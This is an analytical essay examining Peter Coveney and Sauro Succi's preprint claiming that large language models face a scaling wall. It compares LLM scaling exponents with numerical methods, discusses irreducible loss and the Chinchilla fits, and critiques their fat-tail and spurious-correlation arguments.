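# Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi's argument that large language models face a scaling wall

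## The claim: each gain in accuracy costs too much

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. Since about 2020 the companies that build these models have improved them largely by adding parameters, text and computing, and their use of chips and electricity has risen steeply. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, July 2025) argues that this approach cannot make the models reliable enough for science, because each further gain in accuracy requires far too many resources. It adds that the way the models learn makes their errors accumulate. The paper does not address danger from AI.

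Peter Coveney is a chemist who directs the Centre for Computational Science at University College London, and Sauro Succi is a physicist at the Italian Institute of Technology in Rome. Both work on computer simulation of physical systems, a field in which a method normally comes with a formula for how fast its error shrinks as the computer gets bigger. Their preprint, posted on 25 July 2025 and revised on 30 July, looks for the same kind of formula in language models. It does not seem to have been published in a journal since. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, their June 2026 follow-up (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026), still cited it as a preprint.

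Coveney and Succi had criticized "big data" on similar grounds for years. In *Big data need big theory too*, Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016) complained that machine learning only fits curves to existing data and fails outside the range of those data. They wanted theory to guide which data scientists collect. Succi and Coveney's *Big data* (2019) came closer to the 2025 argument. The uncertainty of an average normally shrinks as one over the square root of the number of measurements, but they warned that it can shrink far more slowly in systems where extreme events are common. In their example, halving the uncertainty takes 256 times as much data. That example relied on a rough estimate of the exponent (1/8), but by 2025 they had measured exponents to use instead.

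### Loss, scaling laws and exponents

The measurements are of a model's loss. A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 50% for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 1% gives 4.6, and a probability of 100% gives zero. An average loss of 6 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 400 for the right token, and a loss of 3 to about 1 in 20. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

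How far it goes down depends on size, and in a surprisingly regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study mostly by researchers at OpenAI, trained many models on text from the web. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, and the training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When only one resource held a model back, the loss followed a single formula:

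$$L = \left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-a}$$

Here $N$ is the amount of the resource (parameters, tokens of text, or computation), $N_c$ is a fitted constant, and $a$ is the scaling exponent. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law. It makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and $a$ is the steepness of the line. If $a$ were 1, doubling the resource would halve the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found exponents far below 1. For parameters the exponent was 0.076, so doubling the size of the model multiplies the loss by 0.95.

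Coveney and Succi take their numbers from that study and mostly reproduce them correctly. They give an exponent of 0.075 for parameters, where the original has 0.076, and their exponents for text (0.095) and computation (0.05) match the original. Their constant $N_c$ for computation is 2.3 × 10⁸, against 3.1 × 10⁸ in the original's summary equations. Neither difference matters, since the resources needed for an improvement depend only on the exponent, and the exponents agree to within about 1%. For most of their comparisons they round all three exponents up to 0.1, which they call generous. Later fits add a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove, and they yield much larger exponents, from 0.28 to 0.37 in the two that *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) cites. How these larger exponents affect the resources needed is part of the dispute over whether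 loss measures error at all.

### What a tenfold improvement costs

By this formula, dividing the loss by a factor $r$ requires multiplying the resource by $r^{1/a}$. A small $a$ makes this multiplier large because $a$ is in the denominator of the exponent.

Coveney and Succi compare this with two standard methods of scientific computing. One is a grid method, which replaces a smooth curve with its values at evenly spaced points. To estimate the slope at a point, for instance, the computer takes the values a small distance $h$ to either side, subtracts them and divides by $2h$. The error is proportional to $h^2$, so doubling the number of points on a line cuts the error to a quarter. This makes the method second-order, with an exponent of 2 in one dimension. The other is the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Its error falls as one over the square root of the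 number of samples, an exponent of 1/2, which people who use the method already consider slow.

| Method or resource | Exponent | Resources needed to halve the error | Resources needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order grid, one dimension | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language model, rounded figure | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times |
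| Language model, text | 0.095 | about 1,500 times | 3 × 10¹⁰ times |
| Language model, parameters | 0.076 | about 9,100 times | 1.4 × 10¹³ times |
| Language model, computation | 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

Rounding the exponent to 0.1 understates the resources needed. At the measured exponent for parameters, a tenfold cut in error requires about 1,400 times as many parameters as it would at 0.1. The last four rows also overlap, since the extra computation goes into training a larger model on more text.

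The threefold figure for the grid understates the computation needed because it counts only grid points. A simulation of something that moves must also step through time, and a finer grid needs shorter steps. By the preprint's formula, a second-order simulation of waves in three dimensions has an exponent of 1/2 when one counts operations, so a tenfold cut in error takes 100 times as many operations, as with Monte Carlo. That figure is fairer to compare with the row for computation, and the gap is still eighteen orders of magnitude.

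Coveney and Succi mistakenly apply the figure of 10²⁰ to power consumption. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 is for the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, whereas power is energy per unit of time. The electricity a run uses is proportional to the number of operations only if chips do the same work per joule, and spreading a run over more days lowers the power it draws. The formula gives 10²⁰ times more operations, which is still infeasible.

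A bigger reservation is that nobody has seen a tenfold cut in loss, and the 2020 study suggests nobody will. The preprint's graph comparing language models with Monte Carlo runs from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ parameters. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail at or before roughly 10¹² parameters, at a loss of about 1.7, although they thought these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. They reasoned that the line must flatten somewhere because text is not fully predictable and the loss therefore cannot reach zero. A tenfold improvement on a loss of 3 would bring it to 0.3, far below their estimate. The figures of 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ are best read as illustrations of how shallow the slope is, since a tenfold cut may be impossible. The figure for halving the loss has better support because a halving lies within the measured range, and the 2026 follow-up uses it as its example.

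### Why the comparison is less lopsided than it looks

Coveney and Succi concede that language models can handle problems with very many dimensions, which grid methods cannot do at all. A grid that needs $n$ points in one dimension needs $n^2$ in two and $n^3$ in three, a problem known as the "curse of dimensionality". A method of order $p$ in $d$ dimensions therefore has an exponent of only $p/d$ when error is measured against the number of points. For a second-order grid, this exponent falls below that of Monte Carlo above four dimensions, and below a language model's 0.1 above twenty.

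Text has far more than twenty dimensions. Coveney and Succi treat a passage of 100 ten-letter words as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. To reach an exponent of 0.1, a grid method would have to be accurate to order 100, which they call "completely unimaginable", and no computer could store the grid anyway. They concede that AI may compare best with conventional simulation on problems of very high dimension.

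Coveney and Succi reply that Monte Carlo also works in high dimensions and keeps its exponent of 1/2. A simulation of 100 rigid molecules with 12 degrees of freedom each has 1,200 dimensions and runs comfortably on a present-day supercomputer. The method works because it concentrates its samples where they matter. For 100 spherical molecules, a blind random move would have one chance in 10²⁶⁰ of reaching a useful configuration.

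The example proves less than it seems to. As Coveney and Succi note in passing in the preprint, Monte Carlo simulations usually aim at average properties, not a single trajectory. Predicting the next word of a particular document is not a matter of averages, and no Monte Carlo scheme does it with an exponent of 1/2. So the table compares two kinds of problem rather than two methods for the same problem. Refining the answer takes little computation for one kind and a great deal for the other, which until recently had no workable method. Coveney and Succi would reply that an exponent of 0.1 is too low whatever the alternatives. They attribute the low exponent to the same mechanism that makes errors accumulate.

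### Two senses of "wall"

The word "wall" in the preprint's title suggests that progress is about to stop, which is how most people use it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, recalled in Fortune (2025) that he first aired his doubts about scaling in March 2022, in an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Coveney and Succi define a wall more strictly, as a change of sign in the exponent, so that beyond a certain point more resources make the result worse.

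They illustrate it with the slope estimate described above. In exact arithmetic, a smaller distance $h$ gives a better answer, but a computer stores only about 7 digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. As $h$ shrinks, the two values being subtracted become almost equal and their leading digits cancel. Rounding error then makes up more of the difference, and dividing by $2h$ magnifies it. For the function $x^4$ at $x = 1$, the error falls as $h^2$ until $h$ reaches about 10⁻³ in single precision or 10⁻⁶ in double precision. Reducing $h$ further makes the error grow.

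The preprint says that rounding errors deserve attention in language models too, since they grow with the number of operations, but it offers no measurement and does not predict where a similar turn might come. It states that no turn has come so far, and describes the positive exponents as "wall-free, for now". Coveney and Succi call the debate about whether scaling will hit a wall "comparatively marginal" and argue that the obstacle is unsustainable cost. Succi and colleagues repeat in 2026 that there is formally no wall, but that the regime is unsustainable.

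The title therefore describes a wall that the paper does not find under its own strict definition. The looser sense is reasonable but harder to test. A change of sign would show up on a graph, whereas "unsustainable" depends on how much money and electricity people are willing to spend and on what they get for it. A curve that goes flat falls between the two senses. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) counts that as a wall, though one specific to a task, a resource and a range of budgets, and points out that a temporary shortage of data can look just like a permanent floor over a short stretch. The wall was temporary if longer training restores the old slope.

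Coveney and Succi cite GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as a sign that returns were already poor that year. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-4o, and in their judgement it improved in writing and in expressing empathy but not substantially in mathematics or science. This evidence is thin, because the model's size (5 to 10 trillion parameters) was speculative and the sources are mostly blog posts and a Reddit thread. They also contrast GPT-4.5 with o3, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Their scaling argument leaves out such models.

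### The same sum, six months earlier

The philosopher Toby Ord had published the same calculation on 13 January 2025 in *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. An exponent of 0.050 then means that the computation required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. The text required grows as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. He also cites the graph in the 2020 study, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 while computation rises a millionfold. He remarks that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew like that.

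Coveney and Succi write that the consequences of the low exponents do not appear to have been "explicitly spelled out in the scientific literature", and that their paper fills the gap. They do not cite Ord. An essay on a website may not count as scientific literature, so on a narrow reading the sentence can stand, but the sum was not new. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves written of diminishing returns, and had worked out the 5% gain from a doubling. (Readers who want to check will not find their study in the preprint's reference list. The number beside "the OpenAI team" leads to a later paper from DeepMind.)

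Ord drew a milder conclusion. He argued that scaling is poor but predictable, that in 2020 a big company could still fund a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and that the benefits might grow much faster than the loss fell. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computation used in training was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of about three. Together these amount to a twelvefold increase a year, or a millionfold increase in between five and six years. The preprint is more pessimistic in large part because it assumes slower growth. In its illustration, data double every year and, with an exponent of 0.1, information doubles once a decade.

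Ord does not think this can go on indefinitely. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the next halving would need another millionfold increase in computation, and that the one after it would probably be "game over". He disagrees with Coveney and Succi mostly about what the spending achieves. He leaves open the possibility that a small fall in loss could be worth a great deal. They judge the models by the accuracy that a scientific calculation needs, and by that standard they find further scaling "absolutely untenable". This conclusion assumes that loss can stand in for scientific error, an assumption that the preprint itself calls "not entirely correct".

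## Whether loss measures error: the main objection and the authors' reply

Coveney and Succi concede that loss is only a "pseudo-metric" of how good a model's predictions are. A numerical method with zero error gives the right answer, but they write that zero loss has no such meaning, because pushing the loss too low can lead to overfitting, where a language model memorises its training text and does badly on anything new. A slightly wrong guess at the next word is also often harmless, especially in the middle of a chain of reasoning that the model can still revise.

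Coveney and Succi then largely set the caveat aside. They write that the difference between loss and error "would melt away" if language models had to do quantitative work in science and mathematics. They offer no experiment or derivation for this, and it is hard to see why it should be true, since loss is an average over predicted words, whatever their subject. Measuring how calculation errors shrink as models grow would require counting the wrong answers.

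Few experts have commented on Coveney and Succi's preprint, and there seems to be no published rebuttal. In September 2025, commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, complained that the preprint had no "concrete worked-through example" and presented the wall "only through analogy" with numerical derivatives. One of them partly defended it, saying that all deep learning theory consists of similar analogies and equations. The complaint about examples is a little unfair, because the preprint works through the slope of $x^4$ and a toy network with two variables, though neither is a calculation by an actual language model.

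In their 2026 follow-up, Succi and colleagues say critics have repeatedly objected that loss is not comparable to numerical error, because machine learning does not aim to bring loss to zero. As in the preprint, they give overfitting as the reason for not aiming at zero. A better reason, which Kaplan and colleagues gave in 2020, is that text is not fully predictable.

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

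Suppose a model has to predict the tosses of a fair coin. The best possible forecast gives heads a probability of 50% every time. Its loss is 0.69, which no amount of training can lower, even though the forecast contains no error. Similarly, many words could follow "she opened the door and saw a", and even a perfect model of English could only give each of them the right probability. The loss that such a model would still have is called the irreducible loss. Any loss above that is reducible, and it is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Reducible loss is therefore the natural counterpart of error in a numerical method.

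At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the floor by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss of an ideal predictor. The middle term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last term is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The 2020 formulas that Coveney and Succi use have no such constant.

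Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Under the formula, no increase in model size or data could cut the total loss tenfold, to 0.19, or even halve it, to 0.97, because both values are below the irreducible 1.69. The halving that the follow-up uses as its example was possible in the 2020 study only because that study started from very small models.

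A tenfold cut in reducible loss is at least possible. The computation $C$ for a training run is roughly $6ND$, so a fixed budget forces a choice between more parameters and more text. With exponents $\alpha$ for parameters and $\beta$ for text, the best choice makes both penalties shrink at the same rate, as

$$C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also shows that the best number of tokens per parameter barely changes with the compute budget when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the exponent for computation is about 0.154, so cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes roughly 3 million times as much computation. That would require a model with about 26 trillion parameters, trained on about 10 quadrillion tokens of text.

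Three million is more than thirteen orders of magnitude below the preprint's 10²⁰, but it is still a lot. The benefit also looks small when measured in total loss, which would fall from 1.94 to 1.71. The typical probability of the right token would rise from about 14% to 18%, and even a perfect model would reach only 18.5%.

These constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed. Rounding added further error, since writing 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the penalty for limited text by about 13%.

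| Fit | Irreducible loss | Chinchilla's loss | Reducible part | Computation for a tenfold cut in the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 1.94 | 0.25 | 3.3 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.92 | 0.23 | 2.9 million times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 0.16 | 400,000 times |

Chinchilla has about a third less reducible loss under the refit than under the original fit. The loss floor is extrapolated from a fitted curve rather than measured directly, and a small change in the curve moves it by an amount comparable to the remaining reducible loss.

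### The reply: consistency and the running exponent

Succi and colleagues first defend the comparison with numerical methods. A sound method must be consistent, meaning that its error approaches zero as its resources approach infinity. They regard any leftover error, which they call a "pedestal", as an anomaly, usually a sign that the method breaks some symmetry of the original equation. In their view, saying that this limit is irrelevant to machine learning amounts to saying that consistency does not matter to it as a scientific discipline.

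This defence does not answer the objection from unpredictable text. The coin forecaster is consistent despite its pedestal of 0.69, because its probabilities are correct. A language model would be consistent in the same sense if its reducible loss went to zero.

The follow-up does not depend on this point, however. Its authors agree, for the sake of argument, to treat loss as an empirical measure that need not vanish, and they ask how fast it falls. They rescale the loss so that it equals 1 at size $N = 1$ and write

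$$L = p + (1-p)\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad x = \frac{1}{N}$$

where $p$ is the pedestal as a fraction of the starting loss, and $\alpha$ is about 1/3, as in the Chinchilla fit. On logarithmic scales this curve is no longer a straight line. They call its slope at a given size the running exponent:

$$\alpha_p(x) = \frac{x\,L'(x)}{L(x)} = \alpha \cdot \frac{(1-p)\,x^{\alpha}}{p + (1-p)\,x^{\alpha}}$$

The fraction on the right is the reducible share of the loss, so the running exponent is just $\alpha$ times that share. For a small model nearly all the loss is reducible and the slope is close to 1/3. As the model grows, the pedestal makes up more of the loss and the slope flattens. The two parts are equal when $p = (1-p)N^{-1/3}$, which gives a threshold size of

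$$N = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^3$$

With $p = 0.1$ the threshold is 729, and with $p = 0.01$ it is about a million. Succi and colleagues estimate that $p$ is well above 0.01 in practice, since the loss falls only about threefold while $N$ grows by several orders of magnitude. That would put large models far past the threshold. They conclude that the low exponents of 0.05 to 0.1 apply to these models and that the Chinchilla exponent is irrelevant.

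The calculation mostly holds up. Without the term for text, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give a $p$ of about 0.004, lower than the follow-up assumes, and a threshold of about 10 million parameters. Chinchilla has 7,000 times as many. About 13% of its loss is reducible, so an exponent of 1/3 becomes a running exponent of 0.04. Doubling the computation removes about 10% of the reducible loss but only 1.3% of the total, so total loss does fall slowly at this size.

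A low running exponent can mean either that error is large and shrinking slowly or that hardly any error is left. A model that predicted text as well as possible would have a running exponent of zero, which would make it the most unsustainable model by this standard. With $p = 0.1$, the curve passes through the range from 0.05 to 0.1 between sizes of about 9,000 and 130,000 and keeps falling, whereas the word "regime" suggests that it settles there.

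The pedestal could still include some real error. A fitted floor is the limit of the models in the fit, and another kind of model might go below it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, mention that beyond a certain size, models may need to pick up structure in the data that smaller models ignore in order to improve. In that case, more error remains than the fit suggests, but the running exponent can't be used to estimate how much.

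Succi and colleagues could have replied more simply by granting the whole objection and pointing out that large language models would still scale much worse than Monte Carlo. In the Chinchilla fits, the exponent for reducible loss as a function of computation is only about 0.15 to 0.18.

### What the physicists they answer found

Succi and colleagues attribute the point about the pedestal to a group who, they say, consider the published exponents "biased". This is Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a paper that first appeared two months before the preprint. Its main text does not call the exponents biased. (The follow-up also credits those exponents to Anthropic, although they come from the 2020 OpenAI study.)

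Liu and colleagues' paper is about why loss falls as models get larger. A language model represents each token as a list of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the model's width, and it has to represent far more words and concepts than that space has dimensions. It does this by giving them directions that overlap, which is called superposition. When many directions share a space of $m$ dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about $1/m$, for geometric reasons. In a toy network, Liu and colleagues found that the loss from this overlap also falls as $1/m$, largely regardless of how common each concept is.

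They then tested four families of openly available models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as $m^{-0.91}$, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.36 for parameters. When they extrapolated to infinite width, the loss did not reach zero, so their data required the constant. They attributed the remaining loss partly to the intrinsic uncertainty of language. They also suggested that this kind of scaling is reaching its limits because making models wider is inefficient.

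*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) makes a stronger claim that helps Coveney and Succi's argument. It proposes that reducible loss falls as the 1/3 power of parameters and of text, and as the 1/6 power of computation, for reasons that hardly depend on the data. One reason is that softmax, the step that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, slows learning once the model is confident about most tokens. If this is right, cutting reducible loss tenfold requires a million times the computation for any model of the current type, and better data or modest design changes will not alter the exponent.

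Such changes can alter the constant in front. With an exponent of 1/6, halving the constant is as good as having 64 times the computation. Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, was unimpressed by this sort of gain because computer scientists do not count a lower constant as great progress on an exponential problem. A company with a fixed budget would probably disagree. Liu and Gore present the fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and their evidence is firmer for training time than for width and depth.

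### Does the dimension of the data keep exponents low?

The follow-up has another argument for low exponents, which it takes from Sharma and Kaplan. Text has thousands of dimensions, but the features that matter for predicting the next token may vary along far fewer independent directions. Call that number $d$. A model in effect divides this smaller space into cells and approximates the right answer inside each one. Cells of side $s$ require about $N = s^{-d}$ parameters. If the approximation within a cell is linear, its error is proportional to $s^2$ and the loss, which behaves like a squared error, to $s^4$. Therefore

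$$L \propto N^{-4/d}$$

The exponent is 0.1 at $d = 40$. Succi and colleagues put $d$ at around 100 for modern chatbots. They admire the compression this implies, and compare it to a fourth-order grid that places points only where something interesting happens. But they conclude that the exponent must be below 0.1 for any data with $d$ above 40, whether or not loss resembles numerical error.

That does not follow, because Sharma and Kaplan expect the exponent to be at least about $4/d$. If $4/d$ is 0.04, the exponent could still be 0.3. The follow-up also calls the relation a lower bound, but then treats it as an equality.

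The equality also fits language poorly. An exponent of 0.076 would imply that $d$ is about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2 and described the result as "quite far from equality". They had shown that such a gap can arise when a problem splits into independent parts, because a network can learn each part separately and only the largest part determines the exponent. In their experiment, a task made of three three-dimensional parts scaled like a three-dimensional task, although its data had about nine dimensions.

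A further difficulty is that the theory describes how loss approaches its floor, so the relevant exponent is the one for reducible loss. That exponent is about 1/3, which implies a $d$ of 12, even further from 90. The follow-up then has two explanations for the same low exponent. If the pedestal reduces an exponent of 1/3 to between 0.05 and 0.1, the dimension of the data is not needed to explain the lower value.

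For rough data, Succi and colleagues expect still lower exponents, of about $4h/d$, where $h$ describes how the difference between two nearby values grows with the distance between them. It is 1 for a smooth signal and about 1/3 for the velocity of a turbulent fluid. With $d = 100$, turbulence would give an exponent of 0.013. Even that may be too high, because approximating a jagged curve with linear pieces improves the fit no faster than using flat ones, which suggests $2h/d$. The warning could matter to someone training a model on turbulent flows, but the follow-up does not measure the roughness of text and offers turbulence only as an analogy.

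*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents another theory, which does not use $d$. According to this theory, a model with little training text can use only the most recent words, because the influence of more distant ones is too faint to tell from chance. With more text, the model can use words further back, but each extension improves its predictions a little less. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how quickly correlations between words fade with distance and how quickly extra context stops helping. They used these two rates to predict the exponent for text, and the prediction matched the exponent they found in small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

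Liu and Gore put the exponents from this theory at 0.14 to 0.19 and think they describe early training, before the exponent rises towards 1/3. All these values are above 0.1, but even at 0.19, cutting reducible loss tenfold takes about 180,000 times as much text.

### Average loss and correct answers

Reducible loss is a better measure of error than total loss, but it is still an average over every token, and a single wrong token can ruin a calculation. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one digit. If a better model raises the probability of the right digit from 50% to 99%, the average loss falls by only 0.0007. The loss can also fall because a model predicts thousands of ordinary words better, even if it still gets the digit wrong.

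A real example is Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used the same amount of computation but had four times as many parameters and was trained on much less text. By their formula, Chinchilla's total loss is about 3% lower than Gopher's, and its reducible loss is nearly a fifth lower. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher, so its share of wrong answers was also nearly a fifth smaller. The match between reducible loss and wrong answers may be a coincidence, since this is one pair of models and one test, but total loss alone badly understates the improvement.

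In some tasks, loss and mistakes shrink together. Sharma and Kaplan found similar exponents for both in a standard image-recognition task. The relation seems less regular for language models. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post, reports the AI researcher Sara Hooker's view that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in initial training, and that results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent".

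Coveney and Succi write, against enthusiasts for scaling, that a falling loss does not necessarily mean better predictions. By the same reasoning, predictions need not be improving slowly just because the loss is falling slowly. Their claim about scientific reliability depends on the scaling exponent for wrong answers to scientific problems, and neither the preprint nor the follow-up provides a measurement of it.

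## Whether learning makes errors pile up

Coveney and Succi also try to explain why the exponents are so low. They suggest that the feature of neural networks that makes learning possible also makes errors accumulate. In their account, a network produces non-Gaussian fluctuations, which do not follow the bell curve. These lead to "resilience of uncertainty", their term for uncertainty that shrinks very slowly with more data because extreme values are common. This leads to an "information catastrophe", in which errors produce more errors until adding data makes the model worse. They call the final state "degenerative AI", a name borrowed from a 2024 article by Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University.

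It is hard to tell how firmly Coveney and Succi believe that learning makes errors pile up. In their abstract, they present the mechanism only as a likely candidate. In their conclusion, they write of the "inevitability" of degenerative AI, under a heading that calls it avoidable, and concede that it has not happened yet, since the exponents are still positive. They also call the low exponents the "smoking gun" of non-Gaussian fluctuations, but other things can produce low exponents, so this is weak evidence. In their 2026 follow-up, Succi and colleagues explain the exponents by the dimension of the data and do not mention the mechanism.

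### From bell curves to other shapes

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes each sum through an activation function. If that function were a straight line, a bell curve going in would come out as a wider or narrower bell curve, and the network could learn very little. A curved function stretches some ranges of values and squeezes others, and probability piles up where it squeezes:

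$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|J|}$$

The density of outputs at $y$ is the density of inputs at the matching $x$ divided by $|J|$, the factor by which the layer stretches space around $x$.

Coveney and Succi illustrate this by passing 10,000 random numbers from a bell curve through the function $y = \tanh(Wx)$, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The outputs still form a narrow bell when the weight $W$ is 0.1, but form two humps near −1 and 1 when it is 2. The preprint describes the shapes in between as flat, but by the formula the flat shape occurs at a weight of about 0.71, so the third weight they plot, 1, already gives two humps.

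So the outputs are non-Gaussian, but the argument needs them to be fat-tailed, with far more extreme values than a bell curve has. Here there are no extreme values, because tanh stays between -1 and 1. Coveney and Succi admit that non-Gaussian does not have to mean fat-tailed. They add that practical language models mostly use other activation functions, which leave positive signals unchanged and suppress negative ones, and that this protects large signals from developing long tails. Both remarks count against the next step of their argument. Coveney and Highfield (2025), in *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI*, drop the caveat and state, without new evidence, that activation functions turn Gaussian inputs into outputs "with fat tails".

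The preprint's equation also describes a plain layer without attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. Attention might make the tails heavier or lighter, and the equation can't show which. It is also unclear which quantity is supposed to have the tails. A language model's outputs are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so the extremes would have to be in its errors. A plot of the loss on individual tokens would be a first step towards checking this, but the preprint does not include one.

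### What fat tails cost

Suppose, though, that the tails are fat. The preprint's first appendix measures the effect with "amplification coefficients". For an even number $k$, one averages the $k$th power of the deviations from the mean $\mu$, takes the $k$th root and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$a_k = \frac{\langle (x-\mu)^k \rangle^{1/k}}{\sigma}$$

A higher $k$ gives more weight to extreme values. For a bell curve the coefficients grow slowly, from 1.32 at $k = 4$ to 1.57, 1.79 and 1.98 at $k = 6$, 8 and 10. The preprint gives the first as 1.73, because it takes the square root of 3 instead of the fourth root that the definition requires. This error is harmless, but a similar one later in the preprint is not.

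The fat-tailed example is the Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. Real data cannot take infinite values, so Coveney and Succi cut the distribution off at a distance $L = 100$ from the centre. They conclude that $a_4$ is about 100 and that matching the accuracy of a Gaussian process therefore takes 100², or 10,000, times as many samples. But they have again left out a root. The average fourth power grows as $L^3$ and the square of the variance as $L^2$, so their ratio grows as $L$, and $a_4$, the fourth root of that ratio, grows only as $L^{1/4}$. Working out the integrals gives an $a_4$ of 2.7. By the preprint's rule, that means about 7 times as many samples, or 4 times after allowing for the Gaussian's own $a_4$ of 1.32.

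The rule is doubtful anyway, because in a large sample the error of an average depends only on $\sigma$, not on the higher powers. Fat tails matter more for other estimates. Measuring the spread of the cut-off Cauchy distribution, for example, takes about 26 times as many samples as measuring the spread of a bell curve. Fat tails also matter in small samples. Averaging barely helps with fewer than about a hundred measurements, because the rare huge values have mostly not appeared yet. The qualitative point that fat tails call for more data is correct.

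Fat tails still do not explain the low exponents. As long as the variance is finite, they raise the constant in front, but the error of an average eventually falls with the usual exponent of 1/2. The exponent can stay at 0.1 indefinitely only if the variance is infinite, with the chance of exceeding a value $x$ falling as slowly as about $x^{-1.11}$. Coveney and Succi themselves rule out infinite values. A distribution with a very distant cut-off could resemble this one over the range measured so far, but the preprint has no data showing such tails in a language model.

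*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. They trained networks, mostly image classifiers, on growing amounts of data and measured how much versions of the same network disagreed, which indicates the uncertainty due to limited data. In simple statistical models, this uncertainty falls as one over the amount of data. In their networks it also followed power laws, but the exponents varied unpredictably with design choices, and in one setup the uncertainty rose with more data. Their language tests were small. A GPT-2 model learning modular arithmetic showed a power law, while fine-tuning a larger model left its uncertainty flat. Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large data sets typically leave some of this uncertainty, which gives "resilience of uncertainty" some support. They do not trace it to fat tails, and since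 the rate changes with the training method, the shape of the data can't be the only cause.

### Do spurious correlations drown out real ones?

Coveney and Succi have a separate reason to expect trouble from large data sets, which they take from Calude and Longo's *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016). Calude and Longo show that any sufficiently large body of data contains patterns, whatever its origin. For example, every sequence of nine 0s and 1s has three equal digits at equal distances, such as the first, fifth and ninth. Eight digits are not enough, since 01100110 has no such triple. Longer sequences must contain longer patterns, even if they come from coin tosses. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data.

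They then count how many data sets have enough structure to be compressed. A program that shortens a string of $n$ bits by a fraction $k$ must describe it in $(1-k)n$ bits. There are only about $2^{(1-k)n}$ descriptions of that length, and each can stand for only one string. Out of all $2^n$ strings, the share that can be shortened this much is therefore at most about

$$2^{-kn}$$

Coveney and Succi set $k$ to 0.13, close to the average saving of a good compression program in a test that Calude and Longo cite. For a string of 1,024 bits, this makes the share roughly one in 10³⁹. They call this share the ratio of true to spurious correlations, as they did in their earlier paper on big data.

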